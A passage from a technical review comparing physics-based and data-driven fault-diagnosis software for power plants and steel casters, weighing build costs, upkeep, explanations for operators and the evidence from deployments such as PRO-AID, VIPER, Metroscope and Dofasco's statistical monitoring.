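Advocates of physical models accept that they take more work to build. Argonne National Laboratory writes that one may be preferred "when the additional development effort required is acceptable". Much of that effort goes into finding design data, such as the heat-transfer area of each heater. Nguyen and colleagues rejected this approach because paying experts to supply design parameters would be "economically counterproductive" for a tool meant to cut costs. PRO-AID avoids the expense by using a library of ready-made component models and fitting their coefficients to plant records, such as a reactor's startup data.

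The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for utilities, gives the clearest price. Its *Automatic Identification and Quantification of Simultaneous Faults through Digital Twin Fault Inference* (2025) covers commercial software that compares a plant's steam cycle with a physical model fed by live data. Implementation costs less than $1 million and takes six months to a year, including about six months to build the model and arrange a reliable flow of data. A second unit of the same design costs less, and the plant also pays a licence fee. EPRI estimates that the project pays for itself in under a year, but it also estimates savings of about $600,000 a year for a typical unit, so payback is that fast only if the project costs well under $1 million.

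### Reading the piping diagram

Argonne National Laboratory aims to reduce the building work much further. It says that the only plant-specific input PRO-AID needs is the piping and instrumentation diagram, and that a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can convert the diagram into the tool's input file. Argonne gives no error rate for this conversion.

Zhu, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs*, tested Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on a similar task. They ran each method ten times on diagrams of a nitrogen plant with 53 connections and a gas-cleaning plant with 101. When the model read the drawing in one step, it found 86 and 78 percent of the equipment and instrument tags but only 56 and 59 percent of the connections.

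In their best method, one copy of the model listed the tags. A second copy, which was not given the drawing, worked out the connections from the tag names, a short description of the process and a document of general design rules. The method found nearly all the tags and 81 and 74 percent of the connections. Without the description and the rules, the second copy found only 50 and 38 percent.

Newer models may do better, but at these rates about 10 connections in the smaller diagram and 26 in the larger one would be missing or wrong, so an engineer would have to check every line. The best method infers how such a plant is normally connected, so it is most likely to miss whatever is unusual about the plant being diagnosed.

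Calibration would expose some of these errors. If the software missed branch B of the split pipe, it would set the flow in A equal to the total, and the mass balance would be out by 40 kg/s on a healthy line. But if it missed a bypass that is normally shut, every residual would stay at zero until someone opened the bypass. The software would then wrongly report a meter fault or a leak. At Toledo, the naphtha reached the fuel gas drum through an open bypass line.

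Even with a perfect diagram, someone has to match each instrument on it to the right channel in the plant's data system and decide how large a residual must be to count as a sign of a fault. EPRI also warns of delays while IT and legal departments approve the live data connection.

### Calibrating on a plant that already has faults

Fitting coefficients to plant records assumes that the plant was healthy when the data were recorded. EPRI reports that the steam cycles of ageing reactors typically run with three to five faults at once, such as fouled heat exchangers, leaking valves and biased sensors. If branch A of the split pipe were already partly blocked during calibration, the software would treat its coefficient of 0.0163 as normal. It would not raise an alarm until someone cleared the blockage.

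Design data would have exposed the blockage. Fitting a model without them saves expert time, but the model may learn old faults as healthy behavior. Still, EPRI finds that calibrated models tend to match real plants better than models built from nameplate values. A plant could use both by fitting the coefficients to its records and then comparing the most important ones with their design values.

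A data-driven detector trained on the same records would learn the same faults, and it has no coefficient to compare with a design value.

### Training the detector

A normal-behaviour model needs only records of healthy operation, so it can be running quickly. In the EPRI slides *Digital Twin Models and Interfacing with Real-Time Sensing*, Boche (2022) says that such models need little setup, but that getting one running does not guarantee useful analysis.

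The training records must cover the conditions the plant will meet. Agarwal, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Technical Basis for Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Adoption*, studied the pumps that supply cooling water at a nuclear station, where the temperature of a motor bearing rises every summer and falls every winter. A detector trained only on data from November to March could flag normal July temperatures as a fault. Collecting the first training set therefore takes about a year, longer than EPRI's estimate for building the physical model, although most of that year requires no labour.

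Detectors that recognise particular faults need far more data. *Consideration of Artificial Intelligence Application and Impact* (Noble, Seachman and colleagues, 2019) describes one that finds early damage to the combustion parts of gas turbines. It needed 5 to 20 turbine-years of normal records for this one family of faults (6 to 24 months from each of ten turbines), plus 20 examples of abnormal running and records of several kinds of failure.

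Few utilities own enough machines to collect that much data. Noble and colleagues count about 4,100 gas turbines in the United States, spread over more than 800 utilities. The three largest utilities own about 8 percent of the turbines, while four airlines own half of the country's airliners. Sharing records between owners is slow. In a 2023 Idaho National Laboratory report, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, Walker, Agarwal and colleagues found that written agreements to release nuclear plant data can take several months. The laboratory has developed a way to transfer detectors between plants, but the method does not cover connecting them to older plant systems.

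### When the plant changes

Once each system is running, its upkeep depends on how far a change in the plant spreads through the model.

| Change | Physical model | Data-driven detector |
|---|---|---|
| New pump | Refit that pump's coefficients once it has run at several flows | Collect new records and retrain every model that uses a reading the pump affects |
| Replaced sensor | Update its position and scale in the model | Retrain if it reads differently from the old one |
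| New operating mode | Keep the balance equations, and refit curves that covered a narrower range | Collect records in the new mode, then retrain or add a model |

EPRI expects the physical model to need attention only when someone modifies the system or its setpoints. Argonne describes PRO-AID as calibrating itself during operation. If a sensor fails, the tool drops it and recalculates the virtual sensors without it. This would save labour, but someone still has to check that the recalibration has not treated a slow fault, such as the gradual blockage in the split pipe, as normal operation.

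For gas turbines, Noble and colleagues and Boche both state that more than 90 percent of alarms from current pattern-recognition software, the industry's name for normal-behaviour models, end in retraining. Staff would therefore investigate most alarms only to conclude that the model was out of date. EPRI gives no method for the figure, and the same line appears on the slides from 2019 and 2022, so it is probably an expert's estimate rather than a count. Both sets of slides use the figure to argue for adding physics to machine learning.

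Some of that retraining is unavoidable, because healthy machines change too. Boche shows more than a year of health estimates for one turbine's compressor, which follow a sawtooth pattern as the blades get dirty and staff wash them. A detector trained just after a wash would be out of date before the next one. But if nine alarms in ten lead to retraining, a busy analyst may retrain out of habit when the tenth is a real fault, and the detector will then treat that fault as normal.

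### Do explanations reduce upkeep?

An engineer who can see which relation has broken should be able to tell an outdated model from a faulty machine more quickly. In the split-pipe example, suppose a crew replaces part of branch A with wider pipe, which lowers its coefficient from 0.01 to 0.008. At a total flow of 100 kg/s, A now carries 62.6 kg/s, B carries 37.4 kg/s and the pressure drop is 31.4 kPa. Both systems raise an alarm, although nothing is wrong.

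In the physical model, r1 and r3 stay at zero while r2 and r4 both fall to −7.8, which means branch A resists the flow less than it used to. The engineer checks the maintenance log, finds the job that lowered the resistance, and changes one coefficient.

The principal component model gives a squared prediction error of 0.86, nearly eight times its limit. In its contribution plot, the flow in A accounts for 50 percent of the error, the flow in B for 23 percent, the pressure drop for 21 percent and the total flow for 5 percent. These shares are all within about four points of those for the blocked pipe, so a healthy new pipe and a blocked old one produce almost the same chart. Keeping the signs of the differences would distinguish the two cases, because every sign is reversed. But even an engineer who recognised the new pipe would have to gather new records over a range of loads and retrain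 the whole model, because each estimate depends on all four readings.

The advantage shrinks when no maintenance record explains the change. At the reactor, heat transfer in the feedwater heaters no longer matched the physical model, but deciding whether to update the model or repair the heaters required an inspection.

Explanations also add staffing costs. Walker and colleagues point out that staff need some knowledge of a model to follow a technical explanation of its output, so plants would have to train or hire people in each department that uses one.

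For data-driven detectors, Walker and colleagues propose novelty detection, which measures how far new readings lie from the training data and so warns staff when the detector is working outside the conditions it was trained on. But a fault also produces readings unlike the training data, so the measure is most useful on quantities that a fault in the monitored equipment cannot affect, such as the weather or the load. If those are close to the training data and the other readings are not, the equipment is more likely to be at fault.

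The evidence that explanations save labour is indirect. EPRI's retraining figure is for software that does not indicate the cause of a fault, and the slides give no comparable figure for software that does. Argonne and EPRI give reasons to expect a saving, but neither reports hours saved.

### After the builders have left

Many of these systems will still be in use after the people who installed them have left. An engineer who inherits a physical model can read its equations and compare them with the piping diagram, but the reason for each adjustment gets lost. For example, Nguyen and colleagues reset their residuals after the reactor's startup. A successor who did not know this could not tell whether the offset corrected a modelling error or concealed fouling.

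Building a detector requires someone to judge which months of data were healthy, and this is the decision most easily forgotten. Boche lists two common gaps: no process for establishing what makes a good first model, and none for improving it over time. Walker and colleagues add that nuclear plants often have no staff who understand the analytics, even though operators are personally licensed and remain legally responsible for decisions the software informs.

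A plant can pay a vendor to maintain its models. EPRI describes contracts that cover the software, its platform and model maintenance for one fixed fee. The plant then depends on the vendor to judge whether an alarm comes from a model error or a machine fault.

### Barriers to adoption

Cost may matter more than the choice of method. Walker and colleagues group the barriers to machine learning in nuclear plants as historical, technical, economic, regulatory and user-related. American reactors are nearly 42 years old on average, their designers did not plan for upgrades, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 left the industry extremely cautious. The benefit of catching a fault early may appear only months or years later, which makes it hard to credit to the software. Users who know an old system well also tend to find a new one less suitable.

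The report cites surveys of nuclear industry staff about modernising control rooms. Regulatory approval was their main concern in 2012, but by 2022 that concern had fallen by 30 percent and ranked among the lowest, while concern about cost had grown. A later Idaho paper, *Considerations for Introducing Artificial Intelligence into Nuclear Power Plants*, still names cost as the main business barrier. Physical models would face most of the same caution and budget limits, but the shortage of usable data is a bigger problem for detectors.

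### What regulators require

In the United States, regulatory requirements depend on what the software can affect. According to Walker and colleagues, a plant that wants to use AI in a safety-critical system must apply to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to amend its licence. The Commission's strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 defines levels of autonomy from 0, where the plant uses no AI, to 4, where a machine decides alone. Under the plan, scrutiny increases as human involvement falls. Walker and colleagues place a maintenance tool that makes recommendations to a person at level 2. The plan lists explainability as a topic for review, but it prepares the agency to judge applications and does not set requirements. EPRI says physical-model software that monitors steam cycles needs no licensing changes.

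The European Union's AI Act (2024) classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. High-risk systems must be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must allow effective human oversight. The Act does not require them to give a causal explanation, so a well-documented ranking of sensors might be enough, even if the operator still had to find the cause. A tool that only advises on maintenance may not count as a safety component.

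### Counting the hours

A time log could supply most of the missing evidence. A utility with several similar units could run a physical model and a detector on the same equipment for two years, long enough to cover two summers, an outage and several repairs. Staff would record the hours they spent checking diagrams, mapping sensors, refitting, retraining and investigating alarms, along with what each investigation found.

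To measure the effect of explanations, the utility could have the software show them for only a random half of the alarms, then compare how long engineers took with and without them to decide whether the model or the machine was at fault. It should also count how often engineers retrained or refitted a model to a machine that later proved faulty, since a single tube leak missed this way could cost more than years of checking alarms.

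## What deployments in power and process plants have shown

Published accounts of diagnostic software on working equipment are much less systematic than a two-year log of hours. They range from one slide about one pump to seven years of production results. Four grades help to show how much each can prove:

- In a replay, researchers run the software on recorded plant data, usually after the plant has found out what went wrong.
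- In a live pilot, the software reads the plant's sensors as events unfold, and staff see its output for a trial period.
- In routine use, the plant keeps the software running and staff act on its reports.
- With an independently measured benefit, someone who neither built nor sold the software works out what it saved, by comparison with a period or a unit without it.

Replaying recorded plant data exposes a method to real noise, drift and missing sensors, but the researchers can adjust the method until it gives the known answer. Argonne's study of a reactor's feedwater heaters was a replay, and it did not settle the cause of the fault. Routine use shows that staff think the software is worth keeping, but this doesn't prove that its diagnoses are correct.

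### Feed pumps at Monticello

The best-confirmed physics-based diagnosis comes from Monticello, Xcel Energy's boiling-water reactor in Minnesota. *Digital Twins for Health Monitoring to Support Advanced Control* (Nguyen, 2023) reports that PRO-AID diagnosed a fault in pump 1, one of the feed pumps that return water to the reactor, when the residuals for that pump became non-zero. Xcel confirmed that the pump's flow straightener, a fitting that removes swirl from the water, had failed at about 15:00 on day 474.

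PRO-AID identified the faulty pump, and Xcel identified the broken part. This is about what one would expect, since balance equations for a whole pump respond in much the same way to many kinds of internal damage. The diagnosis would have been enough for an operator to decide which pump to take out of service, but a maintenance engineer would still have had to open the pump to know which parts to order.

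*A physics-based parametric regression approach for feedwater pump system diagnosis*, written jointly by Argonne and Xcel staff, probably covers the same failure. The researchers fitted physical models to plant data and correctly diagnosed two real events, a pump fault and a gradual loss of performance. They simulated the sensor faults. The diagnosis held steady while the plant varied its power output, which they count as an advantage over purely data-driven detectors. Both diagnoses are replay evidence. Xcel's finding makes this evidence stronger than most, because the pump's owner had no need to agree with the software, but two events are too few to give a success rate.

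In Argonne National Laboratory's *AI/ML Feedwater Pump-Motor Set*, the PRO-AID software analyzes a utility's archived data, treating a pump and its motor as one system. The researchers added a 2 percent error to the flow meter readings and a similar error to the motor's power readings, and the software identified both. In a blind test, it also attributed a loss of efficiency to extra friction in the shaft bearings and estimated the loss at 1.6 percent. The utility wanted to save money because earlier maintenance had overhauled pumps that were still working within their specifications. Argonne does not report that the utility has since postponed an overhaul based on the software's diagnosis, which is how it would save money.

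### Steam-cycle models and the savings claimed for them

Physics-based diagnosis is in routine use in a different product, the steam-cycle software whose costs EPRI estimated. The software compares the plant's readings with its physical model, then searches for the combination of faults that best explains the differences, using a library of each fault's effect on the readings. Engineers compile the library from handbooks and fault trees, or by simulating each fault. The library resembles the signature table for the split pipe, but it can also show how large each fault is.

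EPRI cautions that separating simultaneous faults depends on how accurate and complete the library is, and it lists false alarms and missed faults among the risks. EPRI says several nuclear and gas plants have installed the software but does not name them.

Metroscope, a French company, supplies such software, and EDF, the power company that runs France's reactors, invested in it in 2018. EDF describes the product as a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the plant, combined with AI that diagnoses the causes of failures and ranks them by importance. A company profile on Populer gives the largest usage figures for any tool discussed here. It reports more than 700 users at more than 100 power plants, including every French nuclear station, and more than 2,000 distinct faults a year, with nine in ten detections confirmed.

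Those figures work out at about 20 faults per plant per year, or one every two or three weeks, which a maintenance team could realistically follow up. But they appear to be the company's own claims, and they don't include who confirmed the detections or how many faults the software missed. EDF is not independent either, because it is the main customer and, according to World Nuclear News' *Framatome to commercialise digital twin-based diagnostics*, Metroscope's parent company. The evidence supports a grade of routine use and nothing higher.

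EPRI estimates a benefit of about $600,000 a year for a typical 1,000-megawatt (MW) unit. About two thirds, or $400,000, would come from recovering lost output, and the rest from catching problems early and from more efficient inspection, training and monitoring. At an electricity price of $40 per megawatt-hour, one extra megawatt earns about $350,000 over a full year, so the $400,000 corresponds to recovering a little more than 1 MW.

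Other figures are of similar size. In May 2026 Giancarlo Lenci, Metroscope's scientific director, told the US nuclear regulator that performance-related faults reduce output by an average of 5 MW, according to the NRC's *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026). If so, EPRI's estimate amounts to recovering about a quarter of the loss. Populer credits Metroscope with helping EDF to recover more than 100 MW. Spread over France's 57 reactors, that is nearly 2 MW each, or less if EDF's gas plants contributed. The figures are close enough to be believable, but they come from a vendor and from an institute estimating the benefit of such products, and none is a controlled measurement.

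Measuring the benefit independently would be difficult. One megawatt is 0.1 percent of a large reactor's output, and ordinary changes in river temperature alter the output by more than that. An evaluator would have to correct for the weather, then decide which repairs the plant would have made anyway. Framatome, a reactor supplier, took on a version of this task when it won a $1 million contract to apply Metroscope's software to an auxiliary system at an operating reactor. According to World Nuclear News, the aim was to demonstrate savings and quantify the return on investment. Several years after EDF's investment, the companies still saw a need to establish the return on this use.

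### Pattern recognition in nuclear plants

Data-driven monitoring is also routine in power stations. Idaho National Laboratory's *Technology Deployment Plan for Emerging Technologies in Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) names thermal-performance monitoring and pattern-recognition software, which relies on models of normal behaviour, as the condition-monitoring tools the industry currently uses.

Scott Nedrow of Curtiss-Wright, which sells such software, described it at the same meeting as Lenci. The software's alarm limits change with the plant's condition, so it can raise an alarm before a reading reaches the manufacturer's fixed limit, giving staff time to plan the repair for an outage. His case study was a bearing oil pump that had tripped without setting off any alarm.

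According to the NRC summary, Nedrow also said that most of the software's alarms come from bad or unreliable instruments. This helps explain why a tool with no causal reasoning can be useful. A failed instrument usually moves one reading away from the rest, so a display that compares each reading with its prediction shows which instrument has failed, as it did for the biased meter in the split pipe. Faults like the blocked pipe, which such a display explains badly, evidently cause fewer of the alarms.

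Nedrow's account appears to conflict with EPRI's claim that more than 90% of alarms from such software on gas turbines end in retraining. Both could be right, because nuclear plants run at steady power for months while many gas turbines start and stop often. Without alarm logs from either kind of plant, nobody can tell how much staff time goes to real faults.

### Cooling-water pumps at Salem

The most detailed attempt to explain a data-driven diagnosis to plant staff concerns the Salem nuclear station in New Jersey. Salem's circulating-water pumps draw river water to cool the condenser, along with grass, debris and marine life. When these clog the system, a fault known as waterbox fouling, less water gets through and it warms up more, so the difference between its inlet and outlet temperatures rises. The pump motor usually draws more current too.

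Idaho National Laboratory, PSEG and an engineering firm, PKMJ, worked on a project that planned a pilot demonstration at Salem (Idaho National Laboratory, 2021). The laboratory and PSEG also developed VIPER, a display for maintenance engineers who may know nothing about machine learning, in a separate project under the Department of Energy's Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program. Walker, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe VIPER's current form and its tests on plant records from 2009 to 2020 in *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance*.

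Even those 11 years of records contained few faults that a classifier could learn from. Staff had logged ten kinds of fault, but only fouling was common, and some of the others had happened only once. The researchers therefore trained their models to recognise healthy running, fouling and one other fault, in a pump's diffuser (the part that turns the water's speed into pressure). The models also had no data on inlet pressure, a useful symptom of fouling, because staff measured it by hand.

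VIPER runs three models and combines their diagnoses by voting. A majority vote gave the right diagnosis in three of four test cases. Using the most confident model's diagnosis was right in all four, largely because a neural network was both confident and correct each time. With only four cases, either rule might do better in practice.

VIPER shows how much weight each reading had in each diagnosis. One method it uses is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour around the case being diagnosed. The neural network and a random forest diagnosed the diffuser fault correctly, while the third model diagnosed fouling.

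- For the neural network, the most important reading was the temperature difference. But the weight on that reading counted against a diffuser fault, and the network reached its diagnosis because all the other readings outweighed it.
- For the random forest, the most important reading was the temperature of one motor bearing, because it lay between about 91 and 108 °F. In the records, the diffuser fault occupies the gap between the two bearing temperatures that are common otherwise.

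An engineer who looked only at the tallest bar for the neural network would have wrongly concluded that the pump was fouled. The random forest's explanation accurately describes the model, but it is hard to see why a damaged diffuser would keep a motor bearing's temperature in that range. Bearing temperatures follow the seasons, and the training set contained very few records of the fault, so the range may reflect little more than the weather on the days when the fault occurred.

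VIPER addresses this problem by showing other evidence alongside the diagnosis. The engineer can compare each reading with its history, plot two signals together and check the operating log, since a sudden change may only mean that someone switched off a pump. Walker and colleagues expect engineers to investigate whenever the models disagree. In the diffuser case, though, the history would have shown an abnormally high temperature difference, which again suggests fouling.

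The researchers also tried an autoencoder trained only on healthy data. It had moderate success detecting fouling but missed every instance of the diffuser fault. They had set its alarm limit at the largest error in the healthy records, so a single unusual healthy sample could have set the limit too high.

VIPER has a help tab where users can ask a language model questions and a vision model describes the screens. On those screens, DT stands for differential temperature, the most important reading for fouling. The vision model expanded it once as "Decision Tree" and once as "Digital Thermometer". Both models were small by current standards, and a newer one would probably do better, but users who need help reading the screen are also the least likely to notice such a mistake.

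### What plant staff said about VIPER

The first version of VIPER, in 2022, showed the models' results and their confidence. Maintenance analysts who tried it wanted to see how the model had reached its answer and wanted its steps to match their own, so the team added charts of past readings. Their request fits a nuclear industry practice that Walker and colleagues call "trust, but verify", in which staff never base a decision on a single source of data.

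People further from the plant asked for less explanation. Respondents to a survey at a 2023 nuclear instrumentation conference were likely to accept a recommendation without understanding the algorithm if the display gave them enough information to trust it.

The researchers later gave demonstrations of two to five minutes at PSEG's innovation fair for its employees. Of the 22 people who commented on whether anything was unnecessary, 17 said nothing was. When asked what was missing, the largest group also said nothing was. Others wanted normal limits on the charts, more measurements, or an estimate of the time left before failure. Three remarks suggested that the speaker feared being replaced by AI.

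Seven people with some maintenance background then took part in a longer test, with a researcher operating the software for them. Most said they used the table of important readings to check the diagnosis, as its designers intended. Five found the diagnostic data clear, and two found it too complex. In slides about the project, Farber and Agarwal (2024) add that newer engineers found the diagnosis clear and the interface fairly easy to use.

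These reactions are encouraging, but people at a fair booth tend to be polite, and no one in either group had to diagnose a fault on shift. In 2024 Walker and colleagues reported growing interest among operators in licensing the software, and Idaho National Laboratory's *VIPER* page offers it for sale. Neither source describes a plant that uses it every day, so its diagnoses remain at the replay grade, and the staff feedback concerns the display.

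Idaho National Laboratory has a second tool, ALARM, which Farber and Agarwal say can monitor a large share of a plant with minimal effort, including systems that usually go unmodeled. They say VIPER, by contrast, is for critical equipment. The laboratory therefore reserves detailed explanation for machines whose failure is expensive enough to justify the work.

### A British case: explanations in sentences

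*A Case-study Led Investigation of Explainable AI (XAI) to Support Deployment*, a paper by British researchers, concerns prognostics, the prediction of how equipment will degrade, in nuclear generation. Its algorithms convert the Shapley values behind a prediction into text that uses the industry's own terms. An engineer would read which measurements contributed most to the predicted degradation instead of studying a bar chart.

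The researchers give regulation as a main reason for the work, because a nuclear operator must be able to justify decisions based on a model's output. They also expect people to read, trust and act on sentences faster. But the text contains the same information as the Shapley values, so it explains the cause of the wear no better than a chart would. The study presents a method intended for deployment but doesn't report any plant using it, so it is replay grade at most.

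### Steel casters at Dofasco

The longest record of use comes from Dofasco, a steelmaker in Hamilton, Ontario. In a continuous caster, liquid steel flows through a water-cooled copper mould with no bottom. The outside solidifies into a shell, and rollers draw the strand out while its centre is still liquid. If the shell tears, molten steel escapes in a breakout, which damages equipment, halts production and can injure people. Operators can often prevent a breakout by slowing the caster, which gives the steel more time in the mould.

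*On-line Industrial Implementation of Process Monitoring / Control Applications Using Multivariate Statistical Technologies* (Dudzic and Zhang, 2004) describes how Dofasco used principal component analysis to give operators time to act. The system started on the No. 1 caster in April 1997 and on the No. 2 caster in February 2002. On No. 2, the model reduces 323 inputs to ten scores. Engineers built it from more than six months of normal operating data, and the inputs include delayed copies of some readings so that the model captures changes over time. Six models cover different operating conditions, and the software picks the right one.

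The main screen updates T² and the squared prediction error, SPE, several times a second. Both are scaled so that the alarm limit is 1, with a warning at 0.8 and an audible alarm above 1. Below the charts is a drawing of the mould with its thermocouples. Operators can open a second screen that ranks the readings by their contribution to the alarm, and others that plot trends. *The world of statistics and steel*, a trade-press article in IT World Canada, describes the operator watching one combined figure instead of every temperature, and looking for the source only when an alarm sounds.

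Starting a cast needed a different model because every reading changes during a start. Dofasco's engineers recorded 60 variables at 800 points in each of 147 normal starts. Some starts take longer than others, so the engineers aligned the readings by the length of steel cast instead of time. They then put each start in one row of 48,000 numbers and used ordinary principal component analysis to find how normal starts differ from the average one.

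### Fewer breakouts, for several reasons

After the system started on the No. 1 caster, breakouts there fell by about 50 percent over seven years compared with the caster's best previous year. On No. 2, Dudzic and Zhang count four likely breakouts that the system helped prevent in 2002 and one more during a start in 2003. The system also caught faults in the sensors that measure the steel's level in the mould, and operators became more confident about running the caster at higher production rates.

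Comparing with the best previous year is a strict test, because an average year would make any improvement look larger. Higher output also strengthens the result, because steel that moves faster has less time to solidify. But the numbers are small, and the chart of No. 1's results from 1995 to 2000 in *Do you know if your Process is Stable?* (Rumpler and Smyth, 2002) has a scale that ends at seven breakouts a year. Dudzic told IT World Canada that the improvement came from the tool "along with all of the improvements that have gone on".

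An operator who slows the caster after an alarm never learns whether the shell would have torn and caused a breakout. Dudzic and Zhang do not count the alarms that slowed production unnecessarily. They recommend setting alarm limits by an acceptable average time between false alarms instead of a textbook probability, which suggests that needless alarms were a practical concern.

Dudzic and Zhang describe one formal audit, of another statistical model at Dofasco that calculates how much chemical to inject into molten iron to remove sulphur. At the end of 1995 the audit found that the model had halved the typical error in the final sulphur content and cut purchases of the chemical by 8.5 percent. That model controls a process and does not diagnose faults. Its benefit is easier to audit than the caster system's because every batch has a target and a measured result. The caster system reached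 routine use, but the evidence for its benefit comes from the engineers who built it.

### Why a contribution plot was enough

Dudzic and Zhang credit the system's success partly to explanation. Staff could trace an alarm back to individual variables, which helped them troubleshoot and accept the method. They also credit training, management support and, above all, involving operators early in designing the screens. Rumpler and Smyth call changes in response to operators' comments "key to successful implementation". Engineers could also replay an event and see what the operators would have seen.

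A contribution plot can spread the effect of one fault across healthy readings, and it cannot identify the cause. This mattered less at the caster than it would have at the Toledo refinery, because the caster's operator has one main remedy, slowing the casting, which works for many kinds of weak shell. Knowing that something was wrong, and roughly where in the mould, was enough to justify slowing down.

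Preventing another breakout requires knowing what caused the last one, and the sensor data may not show it. Leung and Sengupta (2018), in *Wealth of Knowledge Frozen in Time*, investigated three breakouts at the same company, by then part of ArcelorMittal. They sandblasted the broken shells, measured their thickness with ultrasound and lasers, and used a camera on a pole to look inside. They traced one breakout to material that had built up on the rolls below the mould. *Investigation on Caster Breakout During Flying Tundish Change and Separation Plate* describes another breakout, which happened well below the mould area that the statistical system monitored.

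Breakouts therefore did not end, and it is unclear whether the original system still runs. Its engineers documented seven years of use, up to 2004, and Leung and Sengupta do not mention the system. A later project with ArcelorMittal, described in CESMII's *Production of Zero Defect (ZD) Slabs in Steel Continuous Casting*, delivered an improved breakout system and a model that combines physics with plant data to predict slab defects.

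### A gas-mixing station

Dofasco also monitored a station that mixes natural gas with air to make a substitute for coke-oven gas, which fuels its furnaces. Rumpler and Smyth describe the station's software, C-MAP, which distinguishes problems in the process from problems in the controller. It scores a controller by how much of the variation in the controlled reading exceeds the smallest variation achievable. Automation staff investigate the control system if the score leaves its normal range, and staff look for a mechanical fault if the process itself behaves abnormally.

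The software's examples included a faulty compressor that mixed in too little air, making the pressure in the reheat furnaces oscillate. Another was a build-up in the pipes of naphthalene, a solid by-product of coke-making. An operator seeing the oscillation might well have retuned the controller and left the compressor broken. Distinguishing a compressor fault from a poorly tuned controller is a modest explanation, but it sends the right people to the right equipment. The slides show C-MAP connected to the station's live data but report no savings, so it counts as at least a live pilot.

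### Which tools plants kept

| Tool | Highest grade | Who reported it | What staff receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residuals for feed pumps (PRO-AID) | Replay, one fault confirmed by the owner | Developer, partly with the owner | The faulty component or sensor |
| Steam-cycle simulation | Routine use | Vendor, its parent company and an industry institute | Ranked faults and their sizes |
| Pattern recognition | Routine use | Vendor and a national laboratory | Readings that depart from their predictions |
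| VIPER | Replay, with staff feedback | Developer, with the plant's owner | A diagnosis, weights for each reading, and history |
| Shapley values in sentences | Replay at most | Researchers | A description of the main contributing readings |
| Principal components on casters | Routine use, 1997 to at least 2004 | The plant's own engineers | Two charts, ranked contributions and trends |
| C-MAP | At least a live pilot | The plant's own engineers | Whether to check the process or the controller |

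Physical models and data-driven detectors are both in routine use, but no tool has an independently measured benefit. Explanation is among the stated reasons for keeping a tool, but seldom the first. At Dofasco, it helped operators accept a system that the company valued for fewer breakouts and higher output. Nedrow argued for pattern recognition on the grounds that it gives early warning. Lenci listed uncertainty in troubleshooting as one of four problems that his steam-cycle modelling product addresses. EPRI attributes most of the saving from steam-cycle models to recovered megawatts. Explanation is directly useful for this purpose, because a planner who knows how much output each fault takes away can decide which to repair first.

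PRO-AID and VIPER, which explain their diagnoses most fully, have not gone beyond replay in these accounts. This is only weak evidence against elaborate explanations, because both systems came from national laboratories, which don't have a vendor's sales force or maintenance contracts, and a plant may turn down a research tool for reasons unrelated to its display.

Published accounts are also biased towards successful deployments. Vendors advertise the plants that bought their software, and engineers write papers about the systems that worked. A plant has little reason to report that it switched off a diagnostic tool because staff stopped trusting it, but its experience would show what operators need from an explanation better than any of these cases.

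## Do explanations help operators decide better?

Plants rarely publish accounts of the tools they gave up on, so the best evidence about what operators need comes from simulators and laboratories. Whether explanations help matters most to advocates of physical models. These models take more work to build, and that work is justified only if the reasons that come with a diagnosis lead people to better decisions. Operators may ignore the reasons, or find them so convincing that they don't challenge a wrong diagnosis.

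Most experiments compare people who have a support system with people who don't, so they measure the combined effect of the early warning, the named fault, the recommended procedure and the explanation. To isolate the effect of the explanation, an experiment has to keep the diagnosis the same and change only the reasons given for it.

### Licensed crews with PRO-AID

Idaho National Laboratory built a display based on PRO-AID's diagnoses and tested it with licensed reactor operators in a full-scale simulator set up to resemble their own control room. *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2017) describes two rounds of tests. The display covered the system that cleans a pressurized-water reactor's coolant and adjusts its chemistry. Some of the coolant leaves the reactor circuit through a pipe called the letdown line, and pumps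 return it after treatment.

In August 2016, two crews of three operators each dealt with a loss of letdown flow on three versions of the control board. One reproduced the analogue board at their plant, another added large overview screens and touch controls, and the third also displayed fault diagnoses and on-screen procedures with live readings beside the steps. In every run, a temperature controller failed and reduced the cooling water, so the letdown stream heated up until safety interlocks closed two valves.

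In the study by Ulrich and colleagues, a consultant with more than 30 years' experience in nuclear human factors interviewed the crews after each run. The researchers did not compare the crews' performance on the three boards numerically, because six operators are too few for useful statistics. Timings would also have been hard to interpret, because each crew met almost the same fault three times and PRO-AID was not yet diagnosing live.

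It ran live in August 2017 with a single crew of three from the same plant. In one scenario, a small leak opened in the letdown line. PRO-AID detected it in 18 seconds, while the plant's own alarms would have taken 26 minutes. The software could only narrow the location to the stretch between an isolation valve and the coolant filters, and it couldn't tell whether the fault was a leak or a blockage. The display highlighted the suspect components and recommended the procedure for a loss of letdown, which isolates the line while the reactor keeps running.

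The ambiguity mattered less to the operators than it would have to a repair crew, because the recommended procedure was the same whichever fault it was. But the 18 seconds and 26 minutes measure the software and the alarm limits, not how quickly operators notice a leak. Someone watching the trend in letdown flow might have noticed it well before the alarm, and Ulrich and colleagues describe no run without PRO-AID that could show how soon.

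The other live scenario is better evidence that a diagnosis can help people. A seal on one of the reactor's coolant pumps leaked too slowly to set off any alarm. PRO-AID pointed to the seal within a few seconds, and the crew then used the pump's pressures to confirm the leak within two minutes. The researchers stopped the run at that point, so it did not test what the crew would have done next.

### Seeing the reasoning, and seeing past it

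The 2016 crews stressed that the display should show how PRO-AID reached its diagnoses, so that they could check them and learn when to trust the system. Advocates of physical models offer something close to this. But the crews saw highlighted components, a short description of the fault and small trend lines, not the residuals or the faults that each one ruled out. Ulrich and colleagues write that PRO-AID's own output was not meant for people to read, and that someone would have to translate it into the language of the plant's procedures. Dave and colleagues later connected PRO-AID to a language model, which addresses that problem, but their paper reports no trial with operators.

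The 2017 crew compared two forms of explanation on a separate display for the turbine controls. The faults were scripted examples, such as a valve whose reported position did not match the steam flow and pressure. One version of the warning described the mismatch in words, and the other added a graph of it over time. The operators preferred the graph because they did not have to remember earlier values. Ulrich and colleagues did not measure whether the graph made the operators' diagnoses faster or more accurate.

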